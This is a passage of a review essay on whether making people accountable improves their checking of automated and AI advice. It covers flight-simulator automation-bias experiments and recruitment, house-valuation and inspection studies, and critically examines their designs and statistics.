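Employees may have good reason to take outcome accountability as a sign of distrust. Patil and colleagues describe a field study by Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013), in which managers who suspected a group of exploiting any lack of supervision tended to want that group judged on results. American liberals preferred strict outcome accountability for corporate personnel managers, while conservatives preferred it for public school teachers. When the researchers told people that a group had manipulated its figures, those who trusted the group blamed the system, and those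 who distrusted the group wanted a stricter system.

Process accountability can also express distrust. An employer who monitors every step may seem to doubt that staff can choose sensible methods, and Patil and colleagues cite evidence that people under close surveillance become less creative and less trustworthy. Detailed rules can also protect people from blame for following a poor procedure. Outcome accountability gives people more freedom to abandon the procedure, but those who concentrate on results may pay so little attention to their methods that nobody learns why they succeeded.

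Patil and colleagues propose giving employees a fair hearing when they depart from the usual method, and explaining whom the method is meant to benefit. They hypothesize that these measures would make people under process accountability care about results and people under outcome accountability care about methods. The experiments they review do not test this hypothesis.

### Applying the findings to automated advice

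The judgement experiments are most relevant to checks that people can do step by step. If the program ranks an applicant first for a nursing post, the recruiter can look up his registration and compare his employment dates with his references. Process accountability might help her do this consistently. It is less likely to help an experienced doctor who recognises an abnormal scan by its resemblance to earlier cases, because analysing each feature separately may not improve on that recognition.

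Reading more does not always help either. The mock-trial participants who had to explain their process also used more irrelevant information, and a recruiter who had to do the same might overrule a sound ranking because of an applicant's hobbies. Van Rinsum (2020) warns in *How to improve project funding decisions* that managers may also become overloaded and concentrate on unimportant details. In the eye-tracking study the article describes, however, a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes.

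A more serious problem is that the approved procedure often includes automated advice. If the recruiter's firm requires her to consult the ranking, she can satisfy her manager's question about process by saying that she consulted it. He would learn more by asking what she did when a file contradicted the ranking. But if he publishes a list of acceptable answers, she may do only token checks.

None of these experiments crosses process with outcome accountability while recording whether people check automated advice, and Patil and colleagues cite no experiment that does. *What I do or how I do it* has the four groups that such a study would need, but no automated advice. In an experiment on the two forms of accountability, Sluga measured how much participants searched before deciding. Sluga also recorded where people looked while making lending decisions. A study of checking could use these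 measures with the four groups and give every group the same flawed advice.

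## Flight-simulator experiments with students and airline pilots

Much of the early evidence on accountability and automated advice comes from simulated cockpits. In the 1990s, Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. The two groups seemed to respond differently when made accountable.

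### A cockpit with accurate gauges and a fallible aid

Skitka ran the student experiments on a desktop computer with a screen divided into four parts. In the top right, the student used a joystick throughout each flight to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a circle that kept drifting away. This tracking task took most of the student's attention. Below it, a pink square crossed a map. Each time the square reached a triangle (a waypoint, where a pilot would radio in), the student pressed one button if the triangle was red and another if it was blue. In the bottom left, pointers moved along a set of gauges. When one pointer entered a red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge. When three entered red zones together, the student pressed a reset button. If the student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

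The top left of the screen showed messages from the automated aid, which announced these events and told the student what to do. The experimenters warned students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. A student could therefore check any message conclusively by glancing at another part of the screen. Few checks at work are so quick or conclusive. For example, a recruiter who doubts a program's ranking may read an applicant's whole file and still be unsure.

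Skitka first compared 80 students, some with the aid and some without. Each made eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total, about one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to report six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student followed none of them, while 23.1% followed all six. The table compares these errors with results for the events on which the aid was right. Its two middle rows were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's averages. The second row counts any reaction as correct because Skitka wanted to know whether students had noticed the event.

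| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not report | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 2.44 of the six unreported events, so they noticed 59%. Skitka's discussion gives 65%, but only 59% agrees with the overall total of 88.67.

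The aid still helped overall. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the others. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than roughly one event in five.

Students guessed on average that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain their errors. They tracked the circle no better than students without the aid, so they did not visibly use the attention they saved. The two groups also rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that it failed to report, so the gauges were easy enough to read for anyone who kept looking. Motivation could therefore matter. Skitka recorded what students did but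 not where they looked, so the wrong instructions they followed could reflect either the weak or the strong form of automation bias.

### Students who had to answer for their results

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance on a simulated flight and others for the accuracy of their decisions. According to *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, either kind of accountability could reduce automation bias. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that both omission and commission errors fell.

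Both instructions concern outcomes, because they leave the method to the student. Their success seems to contradict the common view that process accountability works better. Outcome accountability probably worked here because luck plays very little part in this kind of task. A student who looks at the gauge will know the right answer, and one who relies on the aid will eventually be wrong, so her results are a fairly good sign of whether she looked. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suspected that anxiety about uncontrollable results does harm, but students with accurate gauges had little reason to feel it.

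In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report on future cockpits, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) distinguish the accuracy of a judgement from its coherence, meaning whether the person used all the relevant information logically and consistently. In the students' task, the two almost coincide, but in hiring, a recruiter can weigh every file sensibly and still choose someone who leaves after a month. Outcome accountability that works in the simulator may therefore work less well for recruiters. Outcome and process accountability are also harder to separate in practice than in the instructions, since a student who expects to justify a score will probably prepare to explain how she got it.

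As Wilkins quotes it, the 2000 article describes accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine that information in more complicated ways. This definition includes the effect that accountability is hoped to have. Read literally, it means that an instruction that failed to make students pay more attention would not count as accountability. It is safer to treat closer attention as a possible effect of having to justify oneself.

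Wilkins also points out that the researcher in the earlier studies was present and acted as an authority figure, so the students may have been obeying the person in charge more than preparing to justify their decisions later. Either motive could reduce errors in the laboratory, but an employer who announces an audit and then leaves people alone with the software might get less checking than the studies suggest.

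Fewer automation errors do not necessarily mean better flying. An accountable student could avoid both omission and commission errors by ignoring the aid and watching the gauges throughout. Judging by the baseline figures, she would handle the aid's 12 failures almost perfectly but lose about 11 of the other 88 events, and her total would fall from about 89 to 84. Researchers who counted only omission and commission errors would consider this a success. A student accountable for her overall performance at least has a reason to keep using the aid.

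### Pilots told that they were accountable, and pilots who felt it

The experiment with professional pilots, published by Mosier and her co-workers in 1998, had less encouraging results. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors, and the experimenters varied whether the pilots were held accountable. This had no significant effect on performance. The researchers then compared the pilots with one another and found that those who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and made fewer errors.

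Two shorter accounts had already presented such results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, described less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. They called accountability a "debiasing" intervention, but the participants may have felt accountable before the experimenters did anything.

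The experimenters could not assign the feeling of accountability at random, so the pilots who reported it probably differed from the rest in other ways. In a hypothetical group of 20 pilots, ten are careful by habit and check the automation, and the other ten do not check it. If eight of the careful pilots and two of the others say they feel accountable, then eight of the ten who feel accountable will have checked, compared with two of the ten who do not, even though the feeling changed nobody's behaviour. Some evidence that such habits matter comes from a later experiment with crews of professional pilots, in which performance on a control flight was among the best predictors of performance on the experimental flights.

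Checking may also influence the feeling. A pilot who has just caught the automation in an error has good reason to think the result depended on her, while one who followed a false alert may prefer to blame the machine. The direction of influence is also unclear in Skitka's baseline experiment, where students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Their doubts may have led them to check, but students who checked would also have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

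The researchers also made this comparison only after the experimental one had shown no effect. Ten unrelated comparisons among people who do not really differ have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result that reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The similar result among students makes a fluke less likely, but it does not rule out habit or hindsight, which could affect students as much as pilots.

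If the instructions had made pilots feel accountable, and that feeling had made them check, errors should have fallen. They did not, so at least one of these steps must have failed or been too weak to detect, and it may well have been the first. In Wilkins's experiment, people who expected an interview rated their readiness to justify their decisions at 5.55 out of 7, no higher than the 5.95 of people who believed that nobody was collecting data. The question may have measured confidence more than a sense of obligation, since people who expect no questions can easily feel ready for them. Still, experimenters cannot assume that telling people they are accountable makes them feel accountable.

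### Cues that pilots remembered but had not seen

The 1998 experiment also casts doubt on people's accounts of their own checking. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. These phantom memories concerned a false engine fire and appeared again in the later experiment, when pilots flew in crews.

Suppose a pilot receives a fire warning and shuts down the engine. A real fire would probably have raised the engine's temperature too. If she later remembers a high reading that the display never showed, she will sincerely report that she confirmed the warning before acting.

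Researchers can reduce impression management by making answers anonymous or by promising that nobody will suffer for admitting the truth, but neither measure helps when someone wrongly believes she checked. Surveys that ask staff how often they verify a machine's output can therefore overstate the amount of checking for both reasons. In the pilots' experiment, the lower error rate among those who felt accountable is stronger evidence of checking than anything they said about their methods.

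The false memories are also a problem for process accountability, which relies on people's explanations. A manager who asks the recruiter what she did when a file contradicted the ranking may get a detailed, honest answer that is wrong. Someone who knows the proper procedure well may even give a more convincing account, because she knows what she ought to have seen. The manager can check for this by comparing her account with a record of what the screen showed and which files she opened.

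### A second person, an order to check and a warning about errors

If people check more when somebody might question them, they might also check more with a colleague in the next seat. Skitka tested this with 48 students who flew alone and 96 who flew in pairs, and later published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick. In each pair, one student did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

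The experimenters also varied the training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told this group that they should check every instruction. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unreported events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither the second person nor the word on the screen made a significant difference. If two students watched independently and each missed events at the average rate, both would miss only about 0.6 of the six events, so the pairs were not acting as two independent checks.

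One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which groups of three trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The multiplication problems may also have kept the co-pilots from watching. And having a partner did not necessarily give either student an audience, since both were responsible for monitoring but neither had to justify anything to the other.

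In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues recommend that flight crews extend to automation the "monitor and challenge" approach they already use with one another. A co-pilot whose job includes asking "how do you know?" would come closer to holding the pilot accountable than Skitka's co-pilots did. In the experiment with professional pilots that ran alongside Skitka's, all the pilots flew in crews of two. The results therefore show that crews still make these errors, but not whether real co-pilots help.

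Training had a clearer effect. Students told that they could check followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions, close to the 3.92 in the baseline experiment. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, not significantly fewer. Those who learned about the errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups but still 43% of the wrong instructions they received.

Ordering students to check did surprisingly little. It made checking their responsibility, but apparently gave them no reason to expect that anyone would ask whether they had done it. In the accountability experiment, students had to answer for their results and made fewer errors. This fits the idea that accountability adds something to responsibility, although the comparison is between separate experiments. Knowing that other people make such errors may work differently, by persuading students that a check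 is likely to find something.

None of the training reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction draws attention to a particular gauge, so a student who remembers the training has a cue to check it. An unreported event gives no cue, so the student has to keep scanning the gauges while the aid displays nothing. In the 2000 experiment, accountability reduced omission errors as well as commission errors. Students who expected to answer for their results may have kept scanning for longer, which would be hard to achieve with a single warning at the start.

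### Why accountability may have helped students and not pilots

The difference between students and pilots may be smaller than it looks. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ, and airline pilots are hard to recruit in large numbers. With 12 pilots in each of two groups, an experiment would detect an effect of half a standard deviation only about one time in five. It would need about 64 in each group to detect the same effect four times in five. A realistic flight also cannot contain many failures, so each pilot provides little evidence. Skitka's baseline task, by contrast, included 12 failures among 100 events.

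The pilots may also have faced a kind of error that effort alone could not prevent. Skitka's students had to read a gauge whose meaning was obvious, whereas pilots in a modern cockpit have to know which indications bear on a fault and put them together. Mosier and colleagues warn in the 2012 report that experienced pilots can often judge a natural scene by its resemblance to earlier ones, but may be misled when they read electronic displays the same way. A pilot who recognises an engine fire at once may see no need for a further check, however accountable she feels. The false memories are consistent with this explanation, since pilots remembered the cues that would normally accompany a familiar emergency.

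Another possible reason the instructions failed with the pilots is that, after years of experience, they may have doubted that a psychologist could tell good flying from bad. Students taking part for course credit could more easily see the experimenter as someone entitled to judge them. If so, the experiment with pilots lacked the well-informed audience that Tetlock's conditions require, and the same instructions should have more effect when they come from a chief pilot or a licensing examiner.

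The most common-sense explanation is that pilots are already accountable. They answer to their airline and to the authorities that license them, and an investigator may examine their decisions after an accident, so a few sentences from an experimenter could add little. Students in a simulator normally answer to nobody, so the same sentences could make a large difference to them.

This explanation does not fit the results in its simplest form, which is that professional life had already made every pilot feel fully accountable. Some pilots did not feel accountable, and they made more errors than those who did. They had room to improve, but the instructions did not help. A weaker version is more plausible. Pilots may have settled ideas about what they are accountable for, which an experimenter cannot easily change. Those ideas do not necessarily favour checking. Mosier and colleagues expect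 that future crews may hesitate to question the automation if doing so would make the flight less efficient, and a pilot who feels accountable for arriving on time has a reason not to question it.

Researchers could test this version by asking students and pilots how accountable they feel before and after the instructions. Feelings of accountability should rise among students and hardly change among pilots. If so, the 1998 result is weak evidence about office staff who have never had to explain how they use automated advice, because their position is closer to the students'.

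## Experiments that make people answerable for decisions taken with AI advice

Later experimenters have tried to make people answerable in tasks closer to office work than the flight simulator, such as choosing job applicants or valuing a house. Most measured how closely people followed the advice, or how well they performed, and inferred from this how much they had checked. The recruitment experiment that logged checking in detail found no significant effect of telling people they were responsible.

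### A warning about errors and a reminder of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a recruitment experiment in which participants were asked to imagine that they worked in personnel selection. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a post as head of marketing and ten more for a post as branch manager of a psychosocial facility. Participants had up to ten minutes per post to choose five applicants and rank them. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 93, most of them psychology students.

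The dashboard had three levels. The first showed all ten applicants with their ratings and a few keywords, enough for a quick choice. The second described each applicant's background, with further pages on education, abilities and personality. The third gave a transcript of the applicant's answers to a chatbot's personality questions. The researchers planted three errors for each post. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only on the second level.

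All participants read a basic description of the dashboard, and one group read nothing else. The warned group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was "essential to verify the dashboard's assessment". The responsibility group instead read that European data protection law protects applicants from purely automated decisions, that participants were therefore "obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment", and that they were responsible for the choice. This group also expected to answer questions about "the reasoning behind your selection decision". The researchers never asked these questions and explained this at the end.

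Half of each group saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The format made no significant difference to their use of the deeper levels or to the quality of their choices.

The researchers measured what they call verification intensity by recording the time, clicks and pages visited at each level. The table gives some of the averages.

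| Average per participant | Basic description | Warned of errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, marketing post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages visited, branch manager | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Transcript pages visited, marketing post | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Transcript pages visited, branch manager | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Correct applicants out of five, marketing post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
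| Correct applicants out of five, branch manager | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

For the marketing post, warned participants visited a significantly larger number of detailed pages than those who had read only the basic description. For the branch manager post, the only significant differences were in the transcripts, where warned participants spent 32 seconds on average, compared with 15 for the basic group. The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the basic group on any indicator.

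Reading more transcripts is a doubtful sign of checking, because the transcripts could not reveal any of the planted errors. The indicators also gave inconsistent results. For the marketing post, warned participants averaged 231 seconds below the first level of the dashboard, compared with 310 in the basic group. Kupfer and colleagues found that this difference was not significant, so a researcher who had measured only time would not have concluded that the warning increased checking.

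Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. Every group averaged more than four correct applicants out of five, so there was little room for improvement. Participants who visited more of the detailed pages did choose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the marketing post and 0.34 for the branch manager, but this may be because careful people both read more and judge better. Even if the reading caused the better choices, the seven extra pages that warned participants visited for the marketing post would have raised their average by only about a quarter of a correct applicant. An experiment of this size would detect such a gain about one time in four, so the result does not show that the extra reading was useless.

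The researchers also excluded four people who had finished both tasks unusually fast. This is sensible in most experiments, but here it may have removed the people who accepted the ratings without checking them.

Participants' accounts of their checking did not match the logs well. Asked whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law, the responsibility group averaged 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the basic group averaged 2.64. The reminder seems to have changed the reason people gave for checking more than it changed their checking. Warned participants rated their own decisions significantly higher than the basic group did, although they had not chosen significantly better applicants. Two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether they had considered all the information and accepted the ratings unchecked, so they may have been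 giving themselves credit for effort.

### Whether a reminder of responsibility is accountability

Kupfer and colleagues preferred the term responsibility because people can be held accountable only for something they are responsible for. Most of the text they showed participants describes a responsibility, since it cites a legal duty and assigns the decision to the reader. Only the last sentence, about the questions to follow, introduces accountability, and it does not specify who will ask them, what a good answer would be or what would happen after a bad one. Psychology students often fill in questionnaires, so they may have expected the questions to be another one.

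The instruction met one of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock drew from earlier research, because participants read it before they saw any ratings. But it gave them no audience they could believe was well informed and interested in accuracy, so it is better described as a reminder of responsibility with a weak promise of accountability.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why their instruction failed. The first is that responsibility improves performance when people answer for the process but not when they answer for the outcome. This fits the evidence poorly, because participants in their own study expected questions about their reasoning, and the flight-simulator students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their results. The second, more convincing explanation is that people in a laboratory expect the researchers to evaluate them anyway, so the basic group may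 already have felt responsible.

Another explanation is that both instructions told participants to verify the ratings, so the experiment compared two reasons for verifying them, that the dashboard might be wrong and that the law requires a check. As in Skitka's training experiment, learning about errors had a clearer effect than being told that a check was required.

However, the experiment does not rule out a useful effect of the reminder. For the marketing post, the responsibility group visited 2.15 more detailed pages than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. That range includes the 6.86 extra pages that the warned group visited. The researchers were interested in differences of 0.4 standard deviations, but with about 30 people in each group, a comparison between two groups would detect a difference of that size only about one time in three.

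### An unreliable aid and an announced interview

A small experiment on combat identification gave a more encouraging result. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated visual search task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may protect people against the effects of a poor aid.

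The experiment measured errors, which could fall because students examined the display more closely or because they stopped trusting an aid that was wrong four times in ten. The sample was very small for a design with four conditions. If each condition had 13 students, comparing two conditions would detect even a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) only about half the time. Statistically significant results from experiments this small tend to exaggerate the true effect.

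Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Participants ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent ran another. Each hospital needed doctors, nurses and surgeons to treat its patients, and could give staff to the other. Half the participants read on a training slide that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies". Wilkins told the other half that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story believable. The session ended with questionnaires and no interview.

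Accountable participants gave the agent more staff (13.9 on average, against 9.25). They treated fewer patients themselves (79.6 against 82.6), while the agent treated more (57.95 against 53.2). The combined total was 137.55 for the accountable group and 135.8 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to describe the same experiment, also with 40 participants, so the thesis and the article should count as one result. The article adds that accountable participants took longer to decide.

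Taking longer may mean thinking harder, but the agent gave no advice, so participants had nothing to verify. Wilkins believes accountable participants cared more about the system as a whole. They may also have picked the strategy that would sound best in an interview, since generosity is easy to defend. A workplace equivalent might be a recruiter who spends a long time making a shortlist easier to explain but no better.

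### Relying on an algorithm because somebody will read the answer

Accountability can also make people follow automated advice more closely. In the working paper *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 people recruited online to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Everyone saw photographs, basic facts about the house and the prices of comparable properties. Half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. The others needed it for a small business loan application, a reporting decision that an imaginary loan officer could be expected to scrutinise.

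After making a first estimate, each participant received advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own figure. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, the weight of advice was 0.53 for people deciding whether to sell and 0.72 for loan applicants. At these weights, someone who first valued the house at $300,000 and received advice of $282,000 would settle on about $290,500 if deciding whether to sell, or $287,000 if applying for a loan.

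A simple preference for cautious figures does not seem to explain the loan applicants' behaviour, because without information on accuracy they moved hardly any further towards the human agent's lower estimate than people deciding whether to sell. They gave the human's advice a weight of 0.58, against a figure that works out at about 0.57 for the other group. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people expect an evaluator to value an algorithm for its objectivity. In a supplementary experiment, they gave some loan applicants the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. Those trying to be objective had a stronger preference for the algorithm over the human.

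The pattern changed when participants learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price. Among people deciding whether to sell, the weight on the algorithm rose to 0.65. Among loan applicants it stayed about the same, at 0.70, while their weight on the human's advice rose to 0.79. The researchers had predicted that accountable people would focus more on the 10% of estimates outside that range and forgive them less readily when they came from an algorithm. They had not specifically predicted the heavier reliance on the algorithm when its accuracy was unknown, which makes that finding more tentative.

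The pressure on loan applicants was mild. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern about justifying the advice to others averaged 3.82, compared with 3.44 among people deciding whether to sell. Participants in every condition took about seven minutes, so there is no sign that the applicants studied the comparable sales for longer. The experiment also cannot show whether following the advice was wise, because the advice depended on the participant's own estimate, and anyone who had undervalued the house received advice that was further from the truth. The experiment does support the possibility that a recruiter who expects questions will move closer to the program's score because she thinks a score is easier to defend than an opinion.

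### Sharing responsibility with a colleague or with the AI

An employer may prefer to have a colleague check the advice before it reaches the user. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, studied how people respond to advice that has supposedly passed such a check. Their 181 participants each played a team leader who rated three job applicants in turn. After giving an applicant a first rating, they saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system and then gave a final rating. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance.

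The average weight of advice was 0.06 among participants given no further information and 0.33 among those who had read that an experienced colleague had verified the recommendations. A recruiter who first scored an applicant at 40 and then saw the program's score of 80 would revise the score to about 42 in the first group and 53 in the second.

A mention of a colleague's check was enough to increase participants' reliance on the advice, even though the colleague did not exist. Although it is reasonable to rely more on advice that a competent person has checked, users may respond to a colleague's approval by reading the applications less closely. The colleague's check would then partly replace their own, much as Skitka's pairs of students failed to act as two independent monitors. Zysk and colleagues did not record how closely participants read, so their experiment cannot show whether this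 happened.

Two other groups also showed an increase. Participants who could set the system's priorities reached 0.30, although their settings had no effect on the recommendations. Those who believed that a colleague had used the system to prepare the recommendation reached 0.25. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the verification group differed significantly from the group with no further information, and only just (p = 0.011 against a threshold of 0.0125). The statistics are also inconsistent, because the reported degrees of freedom imply 187 participants.

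Users may also assign responsibility to the AI itself. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's classification. About half also saw an explanation of which features of the car had influenced the classification. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback.

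On average, participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one about once in the twelve tasks, and replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one 0.6 times. Those who found the AI's reasoning clearer attributed more of the responsibility to it, and those who attributed more to it abandoned more correct answers. Matschak and colleagues argue that people who hold the AI responsible feel less need to justify the decision and therefore scrutinise it less. But among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views of its responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer abandoned fewer correct answers.

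The randomised comparison supports only the first step of this argument, that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, below the level of about 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. The later steps rely on questionnaires that participants filled in after the tasks, and people who had often followed the AI may have held it responsible because they had followed it. The researchers did not vary whether participants would have to justify anything.

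Matschak and colleagues propose countering the shift of responsibility with messages such as "Final decision authority remains with you", or with an interface that makes users justify changing their initial judgement, but they tested neither. The recruitment experiment gives little reason to expect much effect from such a message. A required justification comes closer to accountability, if users believe somebody will read it.

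### The cost of overruling a better system

A user who checks conscientiously can still do harm if she overrules a system that is better at the task than she is. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions made with an alert system:

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the user will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's output is known. The user's responsibility is 0 if she always does what the alert indicates, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her actions are unrelated to the alert. For example, if the system flags half the items and she follows it nine times in ten whether or not it flags the item, her responsibility is about 0.47. Douer and Meyer call this share in producing the result causal responsibility,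 and a person can have very little of it while having a formal duty to decide.

In two laboratory experiments, people generally took on the share of responsibility that would have produced the best results. However, people who were poor at the task but had a much better system relied on it less than they should have and took on too much responsibility.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) describes a later experiment in enough detail to estimate the loss this can cause. Students inspected items from a simulated factory, 40% of which were defective, and judged each one by the height of a rectangle. A student working alone could classify about 69% correctly, while the better of two alert systems classified 87% correctly. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for discarding a good item, and lost two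 for missing a defect.

With these figures, a student who always followed the better system would earn about 69 points per 100 items on average, and one who ignored it would earn about 26. If she followed it except on a random quarter of the items, where she used only her own judgement, she would earn about 11 points less than by always following it. She would do slightly better than always following it if she overruled it only when the rectangle was unusually tall or short. In the model, her ideal responsibility is 12% with this system, compared with 69% with an alert system no more accurate than she is.

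The 60 students worked in pairs, with one making the decisions and the other watching from behind. The decision-makers behaved much as the model recommends, so Douer and Meyer warn about excessive intervention but observed little of it here. The observers recognised that one system was better than the other, but they did not allow enough for what the system could do when they judged how responsible the decision-maker was for the results. Douer and Meyer report a similar error among factory managers, who held control-room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

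If the recruiter's manager thinks this way, he will blame her when the program's choice turns out badly, even if she was right to trust it. She then has a reason to overrule the program sometimes, to show that she is doing her job. The experiment does not establish that people do this, since the observers had no power over the decision-makers. But it shows why a rise in overruled recommendations is a poor measure of success when the program is better than the person using it.

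### Experiments on selective use and blame for errors

Measures of average reliance can also miss changes in which advice people follow. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat study selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes. They had found this tendency in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants. The follow-up repeats that experiment but makes some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide. They hypothesize that this will weaken selective adherence, but the abstract gives no result.

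Suppose an official gives a weight of 0.8 to advice that fits a stereotype and 0.2 to advice that contradicts it. If accountability changed both weights to 0.5, the average weight would stay the same, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would miss a considerable improvement. The official might also have changed the weights without opening any more files to check the advice.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial on who takes responsibility for an AI's errors. Participants forecast product demand from two numerical features, most of them with help from an AI tool. Some are told that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others are told that an outside analytics team is responsible. The researchers separately vary what participants read about how the tool was developed and how reliable it is.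 A second experiment will distinguish between liability (who takes the blame), auditability (whether anybody monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI). Each experiment will have about 400 participants.

The registry entry of April 2026 lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 10 December 2027 and no results. It dates the start of the intervention to 10 January 2026, more than two months before the researchers registered their plan, although the plan is described as preceding data collection. The main outcomes are weight of advice and forecasting accuracy, so the trial could show whether blame makes people rely less on an AI and whether their forecasts improve as a result. It is less suited to showing whether people check the advice, because the registered outcomes include no record of what participants consult.

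### What the differences in design can explain

The four experiments that made people answerable differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Evidence within reach | Effect of being answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Check the box!* | Participants with a basic description | Pages about each applicant | No significant change in logged checking |
| Shah and Bliss | Participants not made accountable | The search display | No extra errors with the less reliable aid |
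| Wilkins | Participants who believed that nobody was collecting data | No advice to check | More staff given away, similar total |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | People deciding whether to sell | Prices of comparable houses | More weight on an algorithm of unknown accuracy |

The comparison groups may explain why Wilkins found an effect and Kupfer and colleagues did not. If ordinary laboratory participants already feel observed, accountability will appear to have less effect when an accountable group is compared with them than when it is compared with people who think their actions leave no record. An employer needs to know how much difference an expected interview makes on an ordinary working day, when people probably feel less observed than in a laboratory but more observed than if they thought their actions left no record.

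The kind of evidence available may explain the house valuations. A person can check directly whether a part is defective or a qualification is missing. Comparable sales only narrow the range of plausible prices, so a loan applicant who studies them for longer will still be unsure. When checking cannot produce a clear answer, an accountable person has more to gain from choosing a source that others respect.

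Participants' knowledge of errors could explain more of the pattern. Skitka's experimenters warned students that the aid could fail, and Shah and Bliss's students could probably notice that an aid was wrong four times in ten. In both cases, students who wanted to avoid errors had reason to suspect the aid. The responsibility group in the recruitment experiment had no such warning and no feedback, although three of the ten ratings for each post were wrong. Being answerable may have made these participants want a good shortlist without giving them any reason to doubt the one on the screen. A researcher could test this by warning half the participants that the aid can fail, telling half of each group to expect an interview, and logging which files they all open. If the explanation is right, expecting an interview should increase checking mainly among participants who were warned.

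## Experiments that change who is watching or what accuracy pays

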